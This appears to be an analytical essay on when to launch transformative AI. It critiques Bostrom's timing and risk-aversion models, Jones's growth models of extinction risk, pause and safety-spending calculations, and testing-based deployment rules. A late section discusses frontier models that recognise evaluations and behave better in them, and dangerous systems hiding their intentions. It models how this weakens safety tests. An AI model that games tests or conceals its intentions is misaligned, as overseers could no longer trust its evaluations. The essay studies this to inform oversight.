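Bostrom's main value for risk aversion is 0.26. With 3% discounting and a doubling of quality of life, adding this level of risk aversion to his model raises the best delay from 6.7 years to 8.4 years when the starting risk is 50%. When the starting risk is 20%, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting about 13 months.

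### Where the figure of 0.26 comes from

We cannot work out from gambles alone how quickly extra years lose value. Bleichrodt and Pinto, in *The Validity of QALYs Under Non-Expected Utility* (2005), discuss an earlier survey of testicular cancer patients. The median patient was indifferent between four healthy years for certain and an even chance of ten healthy years or death. Someone who valued every year equally would have needed five certain years. These patients may have valued later years less, or they may have valued all ten years equally but given the 50% chance a weight of only 40%.

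Bleichrodt and Pinto designed their experiments to rule out the second explanation. They told 51 economics students in Barcelona to imagine having symptoms that could come from either of two diseases, each equally likely. One treatment gave 55 healthy years if they had the first disease and zero if they had the second. The other gave 45 years for the first disease, and each student chose how many years it would have to give for the second to make the treatments equally good. The median answer was 2.3 years. The researchers then replaced the zero in the first treatment with the student's own answer and asked again, repeating this until each student had answered six questions in all.

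Every step compensates for the same ten-year loss under the first disease, so the steps must be equal in value, no matter how a student weighs probabilities. The median answers were 2.3, 5.1, 8.2, 12.3, 17.3 and 22.6 years. The first 2.3 years were therefore worth as much as the 5.3 years between 17.3 and 22.6. A power function fitted to each student's answers had an average exponent of 0.74, which gives γ = 0.26. In a second experiment, 32 other students answered similar questions about years with back pain or migraine. The average exponents were 0.81 for back pain and 0.75 for migraine.

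Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues, in *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, used a larger and more representative sample. They asked 977 people in Spain time trade-off questions about illnesses lasting ten years, then used the answers to predict how another 300 people would value the same illnesses as part of a longer sequence of health states. The linear model's predictions differed significantly from the actual answers for 34 of 41 illnesses. A power function with an exponent of 0.65 reduced that number to nine. The published version, *Towards a better QALY model* (Abellán-Perpiñán and Pinto-Prades, 2006), gives the same exponent, which corresponds to γ = 0.35, the highest of the three values Bostrom tests.

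Both studies support a curve, but neither supports adding it in full to a 3% discount rate. Bleichrodt and Pinto name impatience as one possible cause of the curvature they found. Abellán and colleagues write that their curve mixes the effects of timing and quantity, and that it cannot reflect risk aversion because their questions involved no risk. Bostrom discounts first and then applies the curve, so he partly counts impatience twice. If we discount the students' median answers at 3%, the last step shrinks from 5.3 years to 2.9, while the first barely changes. The remaining curvature corresponds to an exponent of roughly 0.9, or a γ of about 0.1. On this evidence, someone who keeps the 3% rate should use a γ much smaller than 0.26.

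### From decades to centuries

The longest period in the student experiments was 55 years, and the curve is based on answers of up to about 25 years. Applying it to 1,400 years assumes that its shape never changes. With an exponent of 0.74, a life ten times as long is always 5.5 times as valuable, whether the increase is from 4 years to 40 or from 140 to 1,400.

Power functions also imply that people will give up the same share of their remaining life for better health, however long that life is. The evidence on this is mixed, according to *On the (not so) constant proportional trade-off in TTO* (Attema and Brouwer, 2010). *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality*, an online survey of 5,367 people, found that value does not rise in proportion to lifespan and supported a power function, but it too covered only ordinary lifespans.

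The break-even risk depends heavily on which function is used to value extra years. Bleichrodt and Pinto also fitted an exponential function, whose value levels off towards a maximum, and found no significant difference between its fit to the answers and that of the power function. Yet extending the median exponential curve to 1,400 years gives a break-even risk of about 16%, compared with 93% for the power function, because the first 40 years on the exponential curve already contain 84% of all the value a life can have.

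The Spanish data favour the power function, since the exponential one predicted answers only slightly better than the linear model. But those questions covered about ten years, and the options differed only in the first year. Bostrom also tests an exponential curve and finds broadly similar launch dates. But he chooses its curvature to match the power function at 65 discounted QALYs instead of fitting it to people's answers, which partly explains the similarity. Discounting makes his extrapolation less extreme, because he extends the curve from about 25 years to 65 rather than to 1,400.

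It also matters why the curve bends. If the students gave later years less value because they pictured frailty, the curve would not apply to a future without ageing. Bleichrodt and Pinto doubt that frailty was the reason, because the curve should then have been steeper for years in good health than for years with back pain or migraine, and it wasn't. People might also tire of very long lives, or find new things to do with them. On the "full cup" view, years beyond about 70 add little in any case. We cannot infer what a ninth century of healthy life would be worth from surveys about the next few decades.

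### Whose risk the curve covers

Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years is an average lifespan. With a constant annual risk of death, about 7% of people would die within a century of a successful launch, and half within 970 years. He averages over these lifespans to get the expected QALYs if the launch succeeds, does the same for a failed launch, and then applies the risk-aversion curve to the two averages. His model therefore includes aversion to the risk that the launch fails, but not to the ordinary risk of death.

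As a result, the model gives too little weight to deaths during the wait. If 1% of people die before a successful launch, the average life in that outcome falls by about 1%, but its utility falls by only 0.74%. If the chance of surviving the launch falls by 1%, expected utility falls by the full 1%. Someone who dies of cancer a month before launch loses the same future as someone who dies in the catastrophe, but Bostrom's method gives the cancer death only about three-quarters as much weight.

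The alternative is to apply the curve to each person's own lifespan and then average the results. Without discounting or a gain in quality of life, this almost removes the effect of risk aversion on timing. From a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years with γ = 0, 11.7 years with γ = 0.26 under Bostrom's method, and 9.5 years with the same γ applied to individual lifespans. The effect is small because launching early and waiting both carry a risk of early death, so aversion to early death gives no reason to prefer either. With 3% discounting and a doubling of quality of life, applying the curve to individual lifespans gives a best delay of about 7.6 years, halfway between the risk-neutral 6.7 and Bostrom's 8.4.

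The break-even risk at γ = 0.26 stays at 93% either way, because uncertainty about ordinary lifespans lowers the value of both options by the same factor. Risk aversion of this kind is a strong reason to ask whether to launch at all, but only a weak reason to launch later. One could defend Bostrom's method by holding that it is worse for everyone to die together than for the same number to die separately, but that is a view about catastrophes, which the surveys behind the 0.26 figure did not cover.

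### Caution about the worst outcome

A person can value the ninth century of life as much as the first and still refuse a gamble that will probably kill them. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends such caution in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). In her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, the value of a gamble is the value of its worst outcome plus a weighted share of the possible improvement. The weight depends on the probability of the improvement, and for a cautious person it is smaller than that probability.

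Suppose the weight is the square of the probability. A launch with a 50% chance of success then gets a weight of 25%, so the gamble on 1,400 years is worth 350 years instead of 700, which is still more than 40 years. The break-even risk p is 83%, the solution to (1 − p)² × 1,400 = 40.

That is the same figure as with γ = 0.5, but for a different reason. With γ = 0.5, 1,400 years are worth only 5.9 times as much as 40, even when no risk is involved. Buchak's cautious person values them 35 times as much and is cautious only about the chance of getting nothing. The lower value of extra years and the caution about risk can therefore apply together. The Spanish questions involved no risk, so the curve from them measures only the value of time. That curve alone gives a break-even risk of 90%, and squaring the probabilities as well lowers it to 69%.

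Bleichrodt and Quiggin (1997), in *Characterizing QALYs under a General Rank Dependent Utility Model*, had already derived conditions for using QALYs when people weight probabilities in a similar way. Economists mostly use such models to describe behaviour. As Bleichrodt and Pinto note, expected utility is still the dominant theory of how people should choose. Its defenders object that someone who weights probabilities may make a plan and then want to abandon it halfway through without learning anything unexpected. Buchak replies that a rational person may care about the spread of an option's outcomes as well as their average.

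Squaring the probabilities has almost no effect on the best launch date if we apply it to each person's whole lifespan. Without discounting or a gain in quality of life, the launch threshold falls only from 18.6% to 18.5%, because a risk-averse person also gives extra weight to the danger of dying before the launch.

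## How much extinction risk do economic growth models accept?

Economists usually begin by asking what risk of death people would accept in exchange for more consumption, the goods and services a person uses in a year. Their growth models treat AI mainly as a source of faster growth and count longer life as a separate benefit.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones imagines an AI that society can switch on and off. While it runs, consumption grows at a rate g, and each year brings a probability δ that everyone dies. A planner chooses the number of years, T, to leave it on. To keep the problem simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which consumption stays constant forever. With today's consumption set to 1, the planner maximises

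exp(−δT) × u(exp(gT))

The first factor is the chance of survival. The second is the utility of a year at the new level of consumption, with death counting as zero. Population size and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they do not affect the best T.

Running the AI for one more year costs δ·u(c) in expected utility, while the extra growth adds g·c·u′(c). The planner should stop when the two are equal, which gives

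v(c) = u(c)/[c·u′(c)] = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today. He values a typical 40-year-old's life at $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years, and divides the $250,000 by annual consumption of about $40,000 per person.

If the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the planner should run it until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ, which now measures how quickly extra consumption, rather than extra years, loses value:

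u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

When γ is 1, the second term becomes log c. Jones chooses the constant ū so that v is 6 today, which makes ū equal to 6 for log utility, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Final consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

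If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never switches the AI on for any of these values of γ, because a year of life is already worth six years of consumption, which is more than the g/δ of 5. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

The result depends as much on setting v at 6 as on the risk. In a later paper, Jones puts American consumption at $56,000 a person, which would lower v to about 4.5. A planner with log utility would then run the AI with the 2% yearly risk for about five years, accepting a total risk of 10%.

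With log utility, the planner also accepts more total risk when the AI is safer, because the planner runs it for much longer. Jones does not discuss this odd consequence. The total risk is 1 − exp(−δT), and δT equals 1 − 6δ/g under log utility, so the total approaches 63% as the yearly risk approaches zero. With γ = 2, the total never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever the growth rate and yearly risk, and with γ = 3 it never exceeds 2.9%.

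### Why unlimited wealth justifies so little risk

With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles and 6.9 if it rises tenfold, and it can never exceed 7. Suppose a single launch would either kill everyone, with probability p, or give everyone unlimited consumption. Launching is better than keeping today's consumption forever if

(1 − p) × 7 > 6

so the break-even risk is 1/7, or 14.3%. With γ = 3, the maximum utility is 6.5, and the break-even risk is 0.5/6.5, or 7.7%. People who already value a year of life at six years of consumption have little to gain from more goods and a great deal to lose.

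Jones's second model lowers these figures, because consumption would also grow without AI. It has a one-off risk at launch and adds up the discounted utility of everyone alive at each date. Write d for ρ − b + m, where b is the birth rate and m the mortality hazard. For γ above 1, welfare per person alive today is then

U = ū/d − 1/[(γ − 1)(d + (γ − 1)g)]

and the break-even risk is one minus the ratio of U without AI to U with it. Jones assumes 2% growth without AI, a mortality hazard of 1% and a value of 1% for ρ − b, so d is 2%. With γ = 2, U is 325 without AI and 350 with immediate unlimited consumption. The break-even risk is therefore 7.1%, half the earlier figure. With γ = 3, it falls to 2.6%.

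These low figures depend on a fixed upper limit to utility. With log utility there is no limit, and unlimited consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction, a result that Jones finds unappealing. Arguably, the limit also rises over time. Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, a forum post that extends Jones's models, reports the economist Philip Trammell's point that unlimited wealth buys a better life now than it could have bought a thousand years ago, because people have since invented new medicines and other products. If new products raised the limit from 7 to 8.4, the simple break-even risk at γ = 2 would double from 14% to 29%.

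### Whose consumption?

Jones fits his utility function to the average American, but the AI would put everyone in the world at risk. He notes that poorer people would accept larger gambles for higher living standards. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average would accept a risk of up to 29% for unlimited consumption, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept only 7%.

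The utility function does not work for most of the world's poor. At γ = 2, utility reaches zero when consumption is a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Below that level, utility is negative, which implies that life is worse than death. Billions of people live on less, so a worldwide calculation would need a different function, or at least a different ū for poorer countries.

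Jones also assumes that everyone shares equally in the gains. If a successful launch brought unlimited consumption to one person in ten and no gain to the rest, average utility at γ = 2 would rise only from 6 to 6.1. The break-even risk would fall from 14.3% to 1.6%, even though total output would still be unlimited.

### The exception for longer lives

An AI that raises growth to 10% a year might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones therefore considers a launch that halves the mortality hazard from 1% to 0.5%, so that life expectancy rises from 100 years to 200. The break-even risks in his second model are:

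| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ = 2 or 3, gains from longer life account for nearly all of the acceptable risk. If γ is 2 and the AI halves mortality without speeding up growth, the break-even risk is 26%.

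Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk. Extra consumption loses value as people grow richer, but an extra year of life adds a full year's utility. In his simplest example, a constant number of people are born each year, each lives for a fixed number of years, and nobody discounts the future. Doubling the length of life doubles total welfare, so it justifies an extinction risk of up to 50% even if consumption doesn't increase.

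Bostrom's 97% break-even risk follows from the same reasoning, with a much longer life after launch. Even with Bostrom's 1,400-year lives, Jones's model gives a lower break-even risk, about 50% with γ = 2 and 10% growth. Under the same settings, it could not exceed 54% even if the launch were the only possible cause of death. The figure is lower because ρ − b is positive, so the model discounts distant years.

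When Jones lowers ρ − b to −0.45%, the break-even risk for unlimited consumption and half the mortality rises to 91%. The rate d is then 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, so a successful launch is worth about eleven times as much as not launching. Much of this difference comes from assuming that births continue at the same rate while deaths fall, which makes the population grow faster forever. Jones argues that this assumption is unimportant and cites the example with a fixed number of births as support. That example shows that longer life can justify a large risk, but its break-even risk is only 50%.

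The claim about units also assumes that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of one person in ten, which Jones acknowledges many people would dispute. Growiec and Prettner (2025) studied how the risks of individual death and extinction should affect impatience, and found that reproduction can partly or fully offset the risk of individual death but not the risk of extinction. For people who care about having descendants, then, lower mortality makes up for less extinction risk than Jones's calculation implies.

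### Growth without AI, and time to make it safer

Jones's first model allows no growth unless the AI is running. Houlden adds 2% growth at all other times and spreads the risk over the years in which the AI runs. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth under AI and a 1% yearly extinction risk, this shortens the best running time from 37 years to 15 and lowers the total risk from 31% to 14%.

With γ = 2, the planner should not switch this AI on at all. Suppose the discount rate is 4%. Running the AI for a year raises the level of consumption by an extra 8%, which is worth 1.33 years of present consumption to each person. But the future without AI is worth 158 years of present consumption, so a 1% chance of losing it is an expected loss of 1.58 years. In Jones's version, the same planner accepted a total risk of 4%.

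Houlden also lets the planner pause before switching on an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk. In one exercise, a six-month pause lowers the yearly risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises welfare only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. The largest gain is 3.27% of the discounted value of the future, and the losses are around 0.4%.

He then asked how long the best pause would be if the yearly risk fell by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. His original table showed a pause only when extra consumption lost value slowly or the discount rate was low. In August 2025, he reported that these results came from an error in his code. It had settled on local optima, which are better than any similar choice but not necessarily the best overall. His corrected code finds worthwhile pauses in cases where the table shows none, but he left the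 table in the post unchanged.

The correction removes a result that seemed to imply that cautious planners should never wait. Solving his problem again for γ = 2, with a risk that falls by 10% a year, gives a best pause of about five years at a 4% discount rate and about 15 years at 2%. The 15-year pause is worth about three years of present consumption to each person. The five-year pause is worth less than half a year, so the planner has little reason to prefer it to no pause.

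### If growth requires a takeover

Jones's model can vary growth and risk separately, but Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that the highest growth and the highest risk come from the same event. They define transformative AI more strictly than usual, as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Those tasks include making decisions, and as long as people make the important ones, the speed at which they decide limits how fast the economy can grow. A growth explosion therefore requires an AI takeover, in which people hand over these decisions or lose control of them.

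Their scenarios depend on four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p1), that it takes over (p2), that its goals are misaligned from the start (p3), and, if they are not, that it fails to correct them when circumstances change (p4). The chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is

p(doom) = p1·p2·p3 + p1·p2·(1 − p3)·p4

If each of the four is 50%, p(doom) is 19%. Growiec and Prettner also consider a case in which AI certainly arrives, takes over with 80% probability, and has a 10% chance of each kind of failure. Here p(doom) is 15%, but the chance of what they call cornucopia, a takeover by an AI that stays aligned, is 65%, compared with 6% in the first case. A planner who looked only at p(doom) would miss most of this difference. These probabilities are illustrative, and Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates of them.

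With what they consider realistic risk aversion, they find that a planner would pay a great deal to reduce extinction risk, and might prefer not to develop transformative AI if the risk could not fall to zero. As in Jones's model, this conclusion can reverse if utility has no upper limit, but the planner would still pay a remarkable amount for safety.

Unlike Jones, they also allow the AI to cause extinction long after the takeover. A planner who discounts the future accepts a delayed risk more readily. In Jones's second model, with γ = 2 and unlimited consumption, the planner would accept either a one-off extinction risk of 7.1% or a permanent extinction hazard of up to 0.15% a year. The one-off risk leaves a 93% chance that the AI never destroys humanity, while the permanent hazard makes extinction certain eventually, after 650 years on average. The planner finds them equally good only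 because a 2% discount rate gives almost no weight to anything more than two centuries away.

### How much to spend on safety

If AI is coming anyway, the planner can still spend money to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with the value of life that US agencies use. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person ($85,000). He estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he sees little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

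In his baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in ten years' time, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable part. If society spends X years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is

1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^X)

Counting only people alive today, Jones finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Giving some weight to one future generation of the same size raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP.

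He also ran ten million simulations that varied the assumptions, including starting risks between zero and 2%. The best level of spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. When he allowed starting risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the value of life it is based on. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 a person. At $10 million a life, cutting risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 a person, about a quarter of the cost. The March 2025 draft appears to count the consumption people give up over ten years as if they gave it up for only one, while it measures the value of life in single years of consumption.

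Counting all ten years changes the best share of GDP to spend in the baseline to zero. With the same assumptions about effectiveness, spending becomes worthwhile only when the starting risk exceeds about 2.4%. At 5%, the best share is about 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates of existential risk were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The model therefore still supports heavy spending at those risks, but not at the 1% he presents as a cautious baseline.

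No experiment supports the assumption about effectiveness either. Nobody knows what fraction of the risk spending a year's GDP would remove, or whether researchers could make good use of even a hundredth of that sum. If the first few billion dollars bought much more safety than Jones's formula implies, some spending would be worthwhile at a 1% risk too.

### Spending or waiting

*The A.I. Dilemma* holds the risk at launch fixed, and the spending paper takes the development of AI as given. Neither paper's planner can choose between a safety budget and a later launch, though Jones mentions in the first that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling.

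The second model gives a rough estimate of the cost of delay. With γ = 2, 10% growth under AI and no gain in longevity, waiting a year before a launch with a 1% risk costs each person 0.6 years of present consumption. The wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least about 0.18 percentage points. On Jones's assumptions about effectiveness, spending 0.6 years' worth of GDP on reducing the risk would lower it by 0.17 points. Delay is therefore better than spending the same amount only if a year of ordinary research would remove more than about a sixth of the risk.

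If the AI would also halve mortality, delay does more harm. At a starting risk of 5%, waiting a year has to lower the risk by about 0.55 percentage points to be worthwhile. This is close to the 0.65 points required when we count only the life-years of people now alive and use the actual death rate.

These comparisons assume that the world is safe while deployment is delayed. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to this assumption in earlier models because faster progress can lower total risk if dangerous technologies already exist. The comparisons also assume a single planner, as does most existing work, according to Timothy Currie's bachelor's thesis on AI races.

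Jones's planner also chooses the running time or the budget in advance and learns nothing afterward. Suppose the planner thinks yearly risks of 1% and 2% are equally likely. In Jones's first model, running the AI is justified at 1% but not at 2%. Surviving ten years with the AI switched on would raise the probability of the lower figure only from 50% to 52.5%, so the planner would have to learn the risk from research and testing instead.

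## Should deployment follow a date or a rule that responds to safety evidence?

A planner can fix the launch date now or choose a rule for responding to what safety researchers learn later. The basic timing model gives a date because it assumes the probability of catastrophe falls at a known, steady rate. Bostrom relaxes this assumption, first by letting the rate of safety progress change once a deployable system exists, and then by supposing that nobody knows how dangerous the system is but researchers can test it.

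### A burst of progress once AGI exists

Bostrom uses "Phase 1" for the time until AGI is ready and "Phase 2" for the deliberate pause after it. He assumes moderate safety progress in Phase 1, when researchers have only weaker systems to study. In Phase 2, he expects progress to be very rapid for some weeks or months, fast for about a year, roughly as fast as in Phase 1 for several years, and very slow after that.

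The planner should end such a pause and launch as soon as the risk is below the basic model's launch threshold, (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). The threshold rises as the rate of safety progress, r, drops from one period to the next, while the risk keeps falling.

Suppose safety work cuts the risk at a yearly rate of 90% for three months, 50% for the next year, 10% for the next five years and 1% from then on. With Bostrom's 2.5% mortality hazard, the thresholds below which launching is better than waiting are 1.0%, 3.4%, 18.6% and 69.3% in these periods. A risk that starts at 50% falls to 28% after three months and 14% after 15 months. The threshold then rises from 3.4% to 18.6%, which is above the remaining risk, so it is time to launch.

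| Risk when AGI is ready | Best pause, constant 2.5% hazard | Risk at launch | Best pause, hazard rising from 0.76% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 months | 2.8% | 15 months | 1.4% |
| 20% | 15 months | 5.6% | 15 months | 5.6% |
| 50% | 15 months | 14% | 6 years 3 months | 8.3% |
| 80% | 3 years | 19% | 6 years 3 months | 13% |

Bostrom's own runs also include 3% discounting, a better life after launch and risk aversion. The best pause in those runs is often months or a few years, though in the forum version Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. In the table, a brief pause seems to depend on his high death rate as well as on the burst. With realistic death rates, a system that starts at 50% needs a pause of six years instead of 15 months.

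The burst also explains why Bostrom favours reaching AGI quickly. Suppose Phase 1 research cuts the risk by 10% a year. If the launch followed immediately at a risk of 50%, an extra year of Phase 1 would lower that risk by five percentage points. If a 15-month pause would bring the risk down to 14% anyway, the extra year would lower it by only 1.4 points. At Bostrom's hazard, a year's delay is as bad as about 2.1 points of risk, so it is better to hurry through Phase 1 and then pause. At the actual death rate, the delay is only as bad as about 0.6 points, so the extra year is worthwhile.

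When Bostrom lets the planner choose the length of both phases, the best choice in many of his scenarios is to reach AGI sooner than it would otherwise arrive. His model allows Phase 1 to shrink to nothing and assumes that this would not change the later burst of safety progress. But researchers who have had five fewer years to develop their tools may well learn less from their first three months with the real system.

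### If the burst does not come

Bostrom gives plausible reasons, but no measurements, for expecting a burst of safety progress once researchers have the actual system. They could run it in constrained environments, probe how it fails as they slowly raise its capabilities, build oversight around it, and use its abilities in their own work. But if AGI closely resembles the systems that come just before it, researchers will have made many of these gains already, and there will be no sudden jump. And if Hunt and Yampolskiy are right that a dangerous system would hide its intentions, its help with safety research will be least reliable when the system is dangerous, which is when researchers most need that help.

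With a starting risk of 50% and Bostrom's hazard, the burst in the illustration gives people alive today about 1,170 expected years. If safety work instead continues at 10% a year, the result is the same as in the basic model, a 9.4-year delay and 910 expected years. At 1% a year, launching immediately is best in the model and gives 700 expected years.

Without a burst of safety progress, the best pause may be much longer, or it may be best not to pause at all. Someone who had committed to a 15-month pause, and then saw progress of only 10% a year, would launch at a 44% risk of catastrophe. This is a good reason not to fix the length of the pause before seeing how the research goes.

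### Testing a system of unknown risk

In Bostrom's testing model, the risk of catastrophe when AGI first becomes available is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. The planner considers all seven equally likely, so the expected risk is 50%. A system's chance of failing a test equals its risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails one test in five.

To update on a pass, multiply the weight of each risk level by its chance of passing. The seven chances are 0.99, 0.95, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01, which add up to 3.5. The expected risk after a pass is then

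Σ r(1 − r) / Σ (1 − r) = 0.685/3.5 ≈ 20%

where r now stands for the risk level. A second pass lowers it to about 12%. A single failure raises it from 50% to about 80%.

These figures are for a system whose risk stays fixed between tests. In Bostrom's model, safety work continues, and researchers run a new test each time that work has cut the risk by another 20%. The expected risk is then 24% after the first pass and 13% after the second, compared with 40% and 32% from the safety work alone.

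Every 0.05 years, or about 18 days, the planner either launches or waits. Bostrom works backward from the last date to find the better choice for each combination of date and test results. The best policy usually involves a short delay. The planner tends to launch within a year or two if the system was not very dangerous to begin with, and later if it was. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing sometimes brings the launch forward and sometimes lowers the risk at launch. The percentage gains in expected utility look small, which Bostrom attributes partly to his tests being infrequent and insensitive.

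Testing can be worth much more in the basic model. Suppose the planner can run one test before choosing a delay, and safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. After a pass, the best delay is about six months, and life expectancy is 1,126 years. After a failure, the best delay is 14 years, and life expectancy is 817 years. The two results are equally likely, so life expectancy averages 972 years, compared with 910 for a planner who waits 9.4 years without testing.

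The test adds those 62 years only because the planner can respond to a failure by waiting. If the only choices were to launch now or never, the test would add nothing on this criterion, because the 80% risk after a failure is still below the break-even risk of 97%.

How much a test changes someone's estimate of the risk also depends on their starting beliefs. Someone who is sure the risk is either 95% or 99%, and thinks both equally likely, would lower their estimate only from 97% to 96% after a pass. Someone equally split between 1% and 5% would raise theirs from 3% to just over 4% after a failure. Tests of this kind can therefore settle the question for people who are unsure, but they will not bring committed optimists and pessimists into agreement.

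### When the system can recognise a test

How much a passed safety test should lower the estimated risk depends on how often dangerous systems fail that test. In 2025 and 2026, AI developers and independent researchers reported that frontier models can often distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use. Some models note in their written reasoning that they are probably in a test, and some behave better when they do. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour after launch, though it does not prove that any model is hiding a plan.

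If every system fails tests half as often as Bostrom assumes, one pass lowers the expected risk only to about 40%, and it takes six passes to lower it as much as two did under his assumption. The single test before the delay then adds 13 years to life expectancy instead of 62, a drop of about four-fifths.

Repeated testing can make up for this only if each test gives the system a fresh chance to fail. Suppose instead that half the systems at each risk level recognise every test and always pass, while the other half fail as often as Bostrom assumes.

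| Passes in a row | Bostrom's assumption | All systems fail half as often | Half of systems recognise every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 12% | 31% | 39% |
| 3 | 9% | 24% | 39% |
| 6 | 5% | 12% | 40% |

In the last column, the expected risk never falls below 39%, however many tests the system passes. A long run of passes mostly shows that the system belongs to the half that recognises tests. Researchers would learn more by examining the system's internal workings or testing it in conditions it cannot tell apart from real use.

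However, a failure still raises the expected risk to 80% under all three assumptions. This is because halving the failure rate at every risk level makes failures rarer but doesn't change the mix of risk levels among the systems that fail.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists studied a similar problem in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop land if nobody can restore it afterward. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that even a risk-neutral planner will make irreversible choices too often if they replace uncertain values with their averages.

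Suppose a road is equally likely to be worth 12 or −10, and a year's study would reveal which. Building it now is worth 1 on average. Waiting is worth 6 on average before the cost of delay, because the planner can drop the road if the news is bad. If delay costs 1, that leaves 5. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value arises only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and there is an opportunity to learn.

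Launching transformative AI and delaying it are both partly irreversible, so we have to compare what each option permanently rules out. A catastrophic launch can't be undone, which seems to be a strong reason to wait. However, delaying AI is different from delaying a road through a forest, which can still be built next year, because the people who die during the delay are lost for good.

For people now alive, the value of waiting for safety evidence depends mainly on whether a system that fails a test can be fixed. Suppose a system has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone if launched and is otherwise safe, and researchers can spend a year on a test that may catch the fatal flaw. If a system that fails the test can never be launched, catching the flaw gives each person only the 40 years they would have had without the system. At the actual death rate, the test must then catch about 96%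 of fatal systems to make up for the deaths during the year. If researchers can quickly repair the flaw and launch, each person gains 1,400 years instead, and the test needs to catch only about 3%.

Even when no one dies during the wait, economists do not think flexibility is always preferable. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the preference for flexibility holds more widely than generally recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

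### Learning in the laboratory or through use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or adopt a faster-growing new one. The new technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. If the disaster happens, half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become.

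Every year without a disaster makes the planner more confident. If μ is the probability that a disaster is coming and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive, then

μ(t)/[1 − μ(t)] = μ(0)/[1 − μ(0)] × exp(−λt)

With λ at 5%, the probability falls from 20% to 8.4% after 20 years and 3.3% after 40. The planner therefore starts with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage and adds others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, but almost 60 years at 3.8% growth. Faster growth slows adoption because it makes a disaster more damaging and gives the distant future so much weight that a short delay hardly matters.

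Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat these conclusions with caution, and the conclusions do not easily apply to a decision about mortality. Nobody dies in their model, so delay only reduces output, whereas about half of the people now alive would die during a 40-year wait. The disaster in the model also damages the economy without ending it. Finally, the gradual approach requires confining the technology to some sectors, which may not be possible with a superintelligence.

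In their model, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence of harm reaches the planner at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They chose this assumption for simplicity, and argue that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the assumption, which he calls "lab learning", and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only by using AI.

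A planner can accept a higher chance of harm if use reveals whether AI is harmful and adoption can be reversed. Suppose there are two periods, and the second counts for 90% as much as the first. In each period, AI brings a benefit of 1 and, if it is harmful, damage of 4. A planner who cannot learn should adopt AI fully if the chance of harm is below 25%, and not at all otherwise. If use reveals harm and adoption is reversible, full adoption is worthwhile up to a 39% chance of harm, because the planner can stop after one bad period.

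If adoption is irreversible, the best level in the first period is:

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Laboratory finds half of harms | Use reveals harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full | None | 69% |
| 27% | None | None | 45% |

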